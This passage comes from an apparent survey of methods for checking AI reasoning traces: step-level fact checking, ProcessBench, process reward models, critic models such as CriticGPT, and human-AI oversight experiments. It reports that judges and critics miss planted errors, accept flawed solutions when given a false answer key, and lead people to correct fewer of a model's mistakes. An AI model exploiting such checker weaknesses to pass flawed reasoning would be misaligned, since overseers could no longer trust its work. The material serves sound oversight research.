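The entailment model was the best at recognising supported facts but the worst at judging inferences. It scored 47.3 on inferences, barely above the 44 or so a checker would get by calling every inference correct. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that it came more than 10 points behind the critic models on logic, which is a problem for metrics such as ROSCOE that use entailment models to judge logic. It probably did badly on logic because it was trained on simple factual statements, not chains of argument. The critic models' weakness was that they accepted inferences too readily.

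Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that the ability to check facts correlates only weakly with the ability to check logic. The evidence is thin, because only five checkers did both tasks. The correlation between their scores in the first and last columns is about 0.1, but it rises to about 0.7 without the entailment model.

Newer results support a narrower conclusion. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) created *GRACE*, a benchmark of reasoning traces from ten models that were given the relevant passages. One half tests whether steps agree with the passages, and the other uses exam questions to test deductions. People labelled 2,044 steps. Across the ten checkers not specially trained for the task, scores on the two halves correlate at 0.96. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79 on facts and 84 on deductions, while the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 54 and 37.

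However, a small model trained as a checker can still be much better at checking facts than deductions. After training on labelled examples of both kinds, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77 on facts, the same as the much larger Gemma-4-31B. On deductions it scored 55 and Gemma scored 78, so a test on facts alone would miss the larger model's advantage.

The instructions given to a model also affect how well it judges. In REVEAL, PaLM-2-L scored 61.9 when it gave one verdict on a whole answer, but 76.4 when it judged the facts and inferences in each step and a program combined the results. In GRACE, Gemma's average score rose from 68.8 to 77.5 when the prompt included definitions of the possible errors. Gemma did worse when it judged one step at a time, which suggests that asking about specific errors helps more than isolating the steps.

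### Splitting a step into claims

A single sentence can contain several claims. One step in REVEAL says that a windmill dunk "is part of basketball, not hockey", and the passages supported only the first half. Later checkers often split the text into single claims and look up each one:

1. A model lists the factual claims in the trace and leaves out plans and repetitions of the question.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "Brown" with "Jaylen Brown".
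3. A search system looks for evidence on each claim.
4. A model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient.

Several systems from 2026 apply versions of this to reasoning traces, but they treat missing evidence differently. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) flags a step as a factual error for the user to review if the sources conflict or there are none. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) has a separate "nonverifiable" label for sentences that contain no factual claim to check.

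Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Thinking to Recall*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,000 questions from each of two collections and sampled 100 traces per question. Most questions asked for a single fact, such as the name of the tenth king of Nepal, and the traces often included related facts before the answer. The same model, with web search, then checked each of these facts separately and could abstain if it found too little evidence. People checked a small sample of its verdicts and found that almost all were right when it did not abstain.

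| Questions | Right answers when all the facts were true | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

A false claim therefore makes a wrong answer more likely, but many traces that contain one still reach the right answer. Hard questions could produce both false claims and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question, and those with false claims were still more likely to end in a wrong answer. In a simulation, keeping only traces whose recalled facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

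These percentages do not directly show how many right answers came from traces with a false claim, because that also depends on how common such traces were. If half of the SimpleQA-Verified traces had contained a false claim, about 39% of the right answers would have come from them. All the figures leave out traces that recalled no facts and traces that the checker could not verify.

In GRACE, 49.5% of the traces with at least one faulty step still reached the right answer. This rate may not hold for ordinary traces, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three judge models had disagreed.

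*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) finds that reasoning models commonly state a false fact partway through a trace but get it right when asked about it separately. The earlier steps seem to cause the error. This is a good reason to check each claim outside its original context, even when a model is checking its own trace.

Training a model only to get right answers may not fix its intermediate claims. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents, which look up information as they reason, could give better final answers while their intermediate steps still weren't reliably faithful to the information they retrieved. When Pham and colleagues rewarded their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, for right answers, its answers improved, but its average score for agreement with the passages, as judged by another model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps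 raised the score to 74.6 and improved the answers further.

### Bad sources and selective facts

A checker that relies on evidence repeats the evidence's mistakes. REVEAL uses a copy of Wikipedia from 2021, so it could label a step that correctly gives a city's 2026 population as contradicted. The danger is greater when a system edits the trace. *CheckRLM* (2026) has a model correct factual errors in the reasoning to match retrieved documents, which could replace a true statement with an outdated one.

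In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to judge an answer from the text alone, partly because reliable sources are not always available. The verdict then depends on what the judge model has learned, which may also be wrong or out of date.

Even with good sources, checking each step doesn't reveal relevant facts that a trace has left out. Suppose a model is asked whether a drug raises the risk of heart attacks. Its trace correctly reports two trials that found no increase and concludes that the drug is probably safe, but it omits a third, larger trial that found a clear increase. A search would support each factual step, and the conclusion is reasonable given the two trials.

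Catching this requires a list of what the trace should have included. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025) built such lists for exam questions in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, and used them to calculate two scores:

knowledge precision = correct pieces of knowledge in the trace ÷ all pieces of knowledge in the trace

knowledge recall = required pieces of knowledge that appear in the trace ÷ all required pieces

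If the list for the drug question contained all three trials, the trace would have 100% precision but 67% recall.

The test covered 13 open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. When the largest of these, with 70 billion parameters, got an answer wrong, 88% of the knowledge in its trace was correct on average, and the trace contained 84% of what the question required. For the weakest, with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 49%. A strong model can therefore reach a wrong answer from mostly true statements, and a reader who spot-checks a few of them may well find no errors.

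However, recall depends on how complete the list of facts is. Hwang and colleagues had four language models write theirs, so a fact that all four overlooked would not count as missing. For the drug question, the score could show that the trace had left out the third trial only if someone already knew about that trial. Low recall is also not always a fault, because a short solution may need fewer facts.

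## Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution: ProcessBench

A reader who knows the subject can usually check each line of a mathematical solution without looking anything up, because the problem supplies the facts. Mathematics is therefore a good place to test whether a checker can find the exact point where a solution goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this by giving the checker a problem and a solution in steps numbered from 0. The checker must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none.

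One problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model began its solution like this:

| Step | Content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adding 360° to an angle does not change its cosine. | Correct |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | Correct |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°). | First error |
| 3 | cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. | Not marked |

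Step 2 omits the minus sign from the rule cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. This changes the value, because cos 208° is about −0.88 while cos 28° is about +0.88. The checker should therefore reply "2". A correct solution could use cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives *n* = 360 − 208 = 152.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, found this mistake by testing the rule with θ = 30°, where cos 150° is negative but cos 30° is positive.

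### Why the marking stops at the first error

Step 3 is a true statement about cosines and follows from step 2, but it takes the solution closer to the wrong answer of 28. Researchers disagree on how to label such a step. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) labelled everything after the first significant error as incorrect. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step counts as correct if it only restates or organises what the trace has established so far, but incorrect if it uses the earlier error to reach a new conclusion.

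Asking only for the first error avoids the problem but loses some detail. A solution with a single error in step 2 gets the same label as one that goes wrong in step 2 and then makes four unrelated mistakes. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the task of finding the first error to science and logic puzzles.

### How the experts marked 3,400 solutions

The problems came from four collections: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues had another model divide all the solutions again into steps of more even size. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

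The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed a qualifying test. They looked for miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions or justifications. Many still hesitated over olympiad problems they didn't know how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and told them to check every step anyway.

Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it, until three had given the same result. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% overall. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions, but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. The benchmark therefore lacks many of the cases that experts find hardest, and a checker may do worse on unfiltered solutions.

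### Right answers with wrong steps

Every solution in ProcessBench ends in an answer that a program can compare with a key, so Zheng and colleagues could count how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step. The full proofs in the later benchmark Hard2Verify don't end in answers that can be checked this way.

| Problems | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
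|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of right answers reached through faulty steps rose steeply with difficulty, and the rise was not due to any single model. On the hardest problems, a right answer was almost no indication of whether the steps were sound. A missing justification counted as an error, which probably explains part of the rise. For example, if a problem asks for the largest possible value, a model can find it by trying a few cases without showing that nothing larger works.

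These rates describe open models from 2024, some very small. The best newer evidence comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step.

That is well below the rates for olympiad mathematics, but the two studies covered different subjects and defined errors differently. Yeadon and colleagues did not count an incomplete justification as an error if the claim was plausible. They could also see the correct answers when they settled the labels, which they warn could have made subtle errors easier to miss.

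Most of the 24 errors mattered little. Eight were in a line of attack that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer they reached. In one of them, the question was how many of a system's characteristic values (eigenvalues) lie below 14. The model claimed that the non-zero values came in identical pairs and counted two of them as below 14. Those two values are different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

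The newer figures for mathematics come from judge models and are hard to trust. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used a judge model to check solutions with right answers, mainly to competition problems. It approved 61.6% of the solutions by the older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those by the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The higher rate is evidence of better reasoning only if the judge notices errors. Taşaltı and colleagues also tested whether such judges do, by making small edits to 720 solutions with right answers. The table shows how often three judges still accepted the edited solutions.

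| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Small DeepSeek-R1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution did not measurably change any judge's verdicts. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly rejected solutions with a wrong final answer, but were more lenient when the same wrong number appeared throughout, even though this damaged more of the text. Their verdicts seem to depend largely on whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

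Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the changed number, so some of the edits in the middle may have been harmless. The judges were also not the strongest models available. Still, if judges miss these errors, their approval does not show that wrong steps have become rare. Newer models may win more approval because they reason better, or just because their solutions are more consistent.

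### Training a PRM on human labels

A process reward model needs many labelled steps to learn from, and there are two main ways to get them. One is to pay people to label them, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The labellers read solutions by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. Neutral was for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unpromising. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

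A process reward model (PRM) learns little from obvious mistakes, so Lightman and colleagues concentrated on labeling solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their best PRM so far. That PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

The trained PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Lightman and colleagues tested it by generating many solutions to each problem and checking the final answer of the highest-scoring one. On recent American exam and competition questions, that answer was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when the scores came from a model trained only on whether final answers were right, and 61.3% when the most common answer was chosen.

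This became the standard argument for process supervision, which trains on labels for steps, over outcome supervision, which uses only final answers. It shows that step labels help a model pick right answers. ProcessBench directly tests a separate ability, whether a model can point to the wrong step.

### Training a PRM on continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used a version of the statistical estimate of utility instead. They had a model finish each solution eight times from the step in question, and labelled the step good if at least one of the eight answers was right. Using the fraction of right answers as the label produced a PRM that was about equally good, so they kept the simpler rule.

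The simpler rule is very generous to wrong steps. Suppose that a model continuing from the false symmetry in step 2 notices the problem with the sign one time in five, and then finds 152. The chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the false step gets a "good" label 83% of the time. In general, if each continuation succeeds with probability *p* and there are *N* of them, independent of each other:

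chance of a "good" label = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | "Good" label with 4 continuations | "Good" label with 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% | More than 99% |

The formula does not measure whether the step is correct. If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time, a correct step will be labeled "bad" about two times in three. The label therefore depends heavily on how good the model is at finishing the solution.

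Using the fraction instead would give the false symmetry a more sensible value of about 0.2. But it would not help with an error like the one about the eigenvalues. A model that continued from the false claim that the two values were identical would still count both and get the right answer nearly every time, so the false step would have a value close to 1.

Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human ones for 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations, 86% of the labels matched, but agreement fell as they added more. They suspected that wrong steps were getting "good" labels, as the formula predicts. The 86% probably does not carry over to olympiad problems, because GSM8K consists of school mathematics, where solutions with right answers seldom contain wrong steps.

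A later paper, *LeanPRM* (2026), takes its labels from a third source, the formal proof checker Lean, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs written in ordinary language.

### What PRMs and critic models scored

ProcessBench scores checkers with a stricter version of balanced F1, in which a flawed solution counts as correctly judged only if the checker identifies the first wrong step. The table gives the average score over the four collections and the two accuracies on Omni-MATH, the hardest of them.

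| Checker | Average score | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: sound solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (PRM) | 42.1 | 14.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K (PRM) | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 71.5 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini (critic) | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

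Critic models can work through a problem before giving a verdict, while these PRMs score each step directly. Zheng and colleagues think this is why the best critics scored higher. But most of those critics were also much larger, and among small models the PRMs did better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 as a critic and 56.5 as a PRM trained on PRM800K.

The kind of label also seems to matter a lot. The PRM trained on human labels did much better than Math-Shepherd, especially on hard problems, although the two started from different base models. This agrees with Lee and Hockenmaier's finding that PRMs trained on utility are worse at recognising invalid steps.

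Researchers still use ProcessBench to compare process reward models (PRMs). *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a Qwen PRM trained with large-scale step supervision still did best overall, while a PRM trained on automatically estimated labels did very badly. The benchmark may leave strong critics little room to improve, since o1-mini already scored 87.9 in 2024.

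Yeadon and colleagues tested newer critics on their physics solutions. Without being given the right answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the flawed solutions and passed 96.1% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 76.9% and passed 82.2%. Some cheaper models performed close to chance. DeepSeek V4-Flash caught almost every flawed solution, but only because it flagged 94.5% of all solutions.

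Finding the exact step was much harder, and on average the eight critics named the right one in only 26.1% of the flawed solutions. However, the right step is itself uncertain. When several people marked the same solutions in a pilot study, two of them chose the same step only 43.4% of the time, though they agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error.

### What happens when the checker knows the answer

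Many evaluations give the critic the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues found that this mostly helps with solutions that end in a wrong answer. Critics caught 30 percentage points more of those, and about 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step. The drop could be chance in so small a group, but there was no sign of an improvement, even though the prompt warned that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning.

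Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the critics that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The critics' rate of flagging these flawed solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Strong models were no less vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, for example, flagged 83.3% of the flawed solutions when given no answer, but only 19.2% when given the false one.

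This could easily happen by accident, because answer keys contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

About 23% of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench (521 out of 2,221) have correct final answers. A program that only compared final answers with the answer key would therefore detect the other 77% without reading any steps, but it would still fail the benchmark because it could not locate the errors.

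### Nine kinds of error

ProcessBench does not classify errors by type, but *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) does. It takes correct solutions from PRM800K and uses GPT-4o to insert eight kinds of error. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, with several for each problem, to test whether a checker accepts different methods. People inspected a tenth of the 6,216 cases and judged more than 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable.

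The scores below combine performance on right and wrong steps. Guessing at random scores 50 overall.

| What the checker should notice | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A redundant step | 50.4 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 58.8 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| A false statement | 73.7 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| A contradiction between steps | 71.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| A rule that does not apply here | 72.2 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
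| A false statement made with great confidence | 78.6 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| A missing condition or premise | 60.3 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| A statement subtly altered to look right | 71.2 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Nothing: the solution is correct | 99.4 | 99.8 | 96.2 |

Both models did better with false statements than with missing premises. This makes sense, because a false statement appears in the text, while a checker can only notice a missing premise by working out what the argument needs. The PRM also performed close to chance on redundant steps. These steps are usually correct, so a PRM that has learned to judge correctness has little basis for scoring them lower.

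A checker that approves everything would also do well in the last row, which makes the near-perfect scores there less impressive. Several PRMs came close to approving everything. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs choose the best of eight solutions to each problem, and compared their ranking on this task with their ranking at finding errors. The two rankings were unrelated (Somers' *D* of −0.05). Math-Shepherd scored lowest at finding errors, but picked right answers slightly more often than the PRM that scored highest. With only seven PRMs, all nearly equal at picking answers, their order on that task may be mostly noise. But a developer who tests a PRM only by the answers it picks could end up with one that misses most errors.

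All these models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores will be out of date. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. The relative difficulty of the categories will probably stay valid longer than the scores.

### Errors that the model takes back

The first-error rule suits solutions that go directly from the problem to the answer, but reasoning models often try something, see that it fails and start again. Suppose the cosine solution had continued after step 3: "But cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so that rule must be wrong. Using cos θ = cos(360° − θ) instead, *n* = 152." The first wrong step is still step 2, so this solution gets the same label as one that ends with 28.

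PRMs can have the same problem. If a solution has six steps that score 0.98 each and a withdrawn step that scores 0.10, the product of its scores is 0.09. A rival solution with six steps at 0.98 and an uncorrected error at 0.60 gets 0.53, so it would rank higher. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score instead of the product, but this gives the same ranking.

Researchers have not agreed on a better rule. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) marks a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues allow a model to try an approach and drop it, but count any false claim it makes along the way as an error. Their annotators disagreed about this distinction more than anything else. Excluding the eight errors that the model repaired or left in an abandoned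 attempt lowers the share of right answers with a false step from 15.6% to 10.4%.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, dropped the first-error rule. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, from early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Marking every line would have taken too long, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into sections by subtask. Annotators with postgraduate degrees recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful, whether it changed strategy, and whether the model reconsidered its earlier work and did so successfully.

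About 68% of these reconsiderations did not lead to the right answer, and 27% of the reasoning was redundant. Both figures may be higher than they would be for ordinary traces, because He and colleagues favoured traces that were likely to contain errors.

Each model had to list every section that contained an error, and all of them did badly. GPT-4 Turbo scored best, with an F1 of 40.8. It found 57% of the flawed sections, but roughly five in eight of the sections it flagged had no error. The best PRM scored 29.2. The most surprising result was o1-mini's score of 19.9, because it had done so well on ProcessBench. Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, since listing every error is harder than finding the first, but they suggest that skill at checking short solutions may not carry over to long traces.

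Critic models did much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. PRMs' scores varied less with length but were lower overall. Most models were best at spotting miscalculations and worst at spotting a poor choice of strategy. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, which is a good reason not to rely on a model to check itself.

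These critics are nearly two years old, and newer ones are surely better, but long traces still cause problems. Taşaltı and colleagues planted wrong numbers in traces by reasoning models that could write up to 65,536 tokens, and judges from 2026 missed them. In a trace that long, full of false starts, a number that doesn't fit may look like another abandoned attempt.

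## A critic that helps a person find errors: CriticGPT and later experiments

A critic model that misses some errors and invents others can still help a person, who can discard its bad objections and act on the good ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on summaries of stories and articles. They asked paid raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. In half of the reviews, the raters also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

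A longer list of objections proves little if some of them are wrong. Saunders and colleagues therefore had the writers of one set of summaries hide a flaw on purpose, record what it was, and later judge the raters' critiques.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

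With the critic's help, raters found more flaws, and their critiques were not noticeably less accurate on average. Because they wrote more critiques, the number of bad ones still rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Across all the summaries, the largest increase was in minor flaws, although raters also found more of the serious ones.

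The passages were long, and raters were told to read only as much as they needed, so some of the benefit may have come from critiques directing them to parts they would otherwise have skipped. Someone checking a trace of several thousand tokens is in much the same position.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe why the company wanted it. ChatGPT learns partly from people's ratings of its answers, so a rater who overlooks a bug rewards the model for writing it. The training had five steps:

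1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They score each one from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it caught the bug, missed another serious problem, or included a nitpick or an invented problem.
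4. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
5. The critic learns to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew of a specific planted bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse than critics whose training included code with planted bugs.

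A search procedure then controls how thorough the critic is. CriticGPT works by quoting a piece of the code and commenting on it. The procedure makes it do this repeatedly, sampling four continuations each time and keeping the best two. It ends up with 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + *w* × number of quoted passages

In an invented example, a critique with two comments has a reward score of 2.0, and one with five comments has 1.4. With *w* = 0.1 the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique scores higher. With *w* = 0.3 they are 2.6 and 2.9, and the long one scores higher. With a higher *w*, the chosen critiques find more real bugs but also report more problems that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

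### What the person contributed

In one of the paper's examples, a function should open files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged this as insecure, because the path of a file in "/safedir-old" begins the same way. It also flagged as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, although the task did not require any other kind of access.

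A person who knows some programming can keep the first comment and delete the second. To test whether people do this, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and those reviewing code typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

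Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how the three arrangements ranked on code with a bug that a person had found earlier.

| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

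The planted bugs were harder to find, and CriticGPT alone also caught substantially more of them than people alone did. Adding a person to CriticGPT did not make the reviews more complete, so the person mostly helped by removing bad objections.

The raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided person's 62.8% of the time, and the joint critique to an unaided person's 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the second result by saying that people with help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure measures how often raters preferred the joint critique, not how many more bugs the helped reviewers found or how much of the code they judged correctly. OpenAI also concedes that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about invented problems, so people do not catch all of them.

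The contractors were not the best reviewers available, but they came from the group whose ratings OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse than the critic mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the programming libraries.

In another experiment, critiques from an early version of the critic also did not significantly help contractors with hard problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct, and could not run the code. The solutions came from many attempts by a model, and a single critique seldom found the mistake in the incorrect one.

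### From code to prose

CriticGPT reviewed finished code, not chains of thought. Answers in its training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, about a tenth the length of the average trace in DeltaBench.

The only evidence from text other than code comes from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on these answers and, when it reported a problem, had a person review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second raters who saw flawless-rated answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

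The comparison probably overstates how well the critic performs. The 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and a confident critique may have persuaded some reviewers of a problem that did not exist. Nobody had planted a known error in these answers, so there was no independent way to check whether the problems were real.

The training method should transfer to prose quite easily. A pharmacist could change 24 mg to 20 mg in step 4 of the syrup calculation, describe the mistake, and then rank critiques by whether they identify it. The critic could quote the faulty step as CriticGPT quotes a line of code.

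Other parts transfer less well. A programmer who doubts a comment can often run the code, but a clinical or legal argument can't be tested that way. Attaching comments to quotations also suits errors in one place, and OpenAI acknowledges that real mistakes can be spread across an answer. If the trace includes no check of what other medicines the child takes, there is no faulty sentence to quote.

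Planted errors can also narrow what a critic looks for. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs the contractors planted. If the pharmacist only changes numbers, the critic may learn to find wrong numbers but miss other kinds of error.

A critic can help only with flaws that it can explain. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes tell that a summary was poor without producing a useful critique of it. McAleese and colleagues found that the reverse also happens. They trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with the code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's overall verdict and its written objections can therefore give different information about the same text.

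### How accuracy can stay level while people correct fewer errors

Someone who finds more flaws in a text is not necessarily better at noticing when the helper is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people notice the helper's mistakes, in the largest of these experiments. Sampura Research led the work, with researchers from Stanford University, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions. The team collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people, with three people answering each of 3,957 questions under each of three conditions.

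The questions came from eight collections. Some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and others were about facts or cultural customs. People answered the questions themselves instead of marking a model's reasoning, and the help did not consist of critiques. In one condition they saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument for it. In another, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

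Shi and colleagues took the most common answer from each group of three people. These answers were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions, so neither kind of help changed accuracy much. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers.

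Both results can be true because people did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, or on 653 questions in every 1,000. The rest of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

| Right answers from people | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 (76%) | 127 (37%) | 625 |
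| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 546 (84%) | 71 (21%) | 617 |
| Difference | +48 | −56 | −8 |

The help added 48 correct answers where the model was already right and removed 56 correct answers where it was wrong. These nearly cancel out, so overall accuracy does not reflect most of the change.

Gemini's help had the same pattern of effects, but the overall result was better. By the same calculation, people gained about 73 right answers per 1,000 on questions that Gemini got right and lost about 53 on those it got wrong. The two-point rise in overall accuracy would look like a success if reported alone, even though people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes.

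The lost corrections matter most when a person is checking the model. A supervisor who could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the people would get 780 of 1,000 questions right with unaided people, who supply 127 correct answers that Sonnet misses. With people who have seen Sonnet's suggestions, the supervisor would get only 724 right.

The 20.6% is the share of questions that participants answered correctly when Sonnet did not. It is not the share of AI errors that they detected, because nobody asked them to look for errors. Shi and colleagues also could not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

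Another mismatch was that, on two of the eight collections, the comparison model could search the web but the assistant giving the help could not. On one of these, a set of factual questions called FACTS, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. Some of that drop may reflect a poorly informed assistant more than misplaced trust in a good one.

Other details do point to misplaced trust. When the model's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They could not see which candidate the model favoured, and the candidates were listed in random order.

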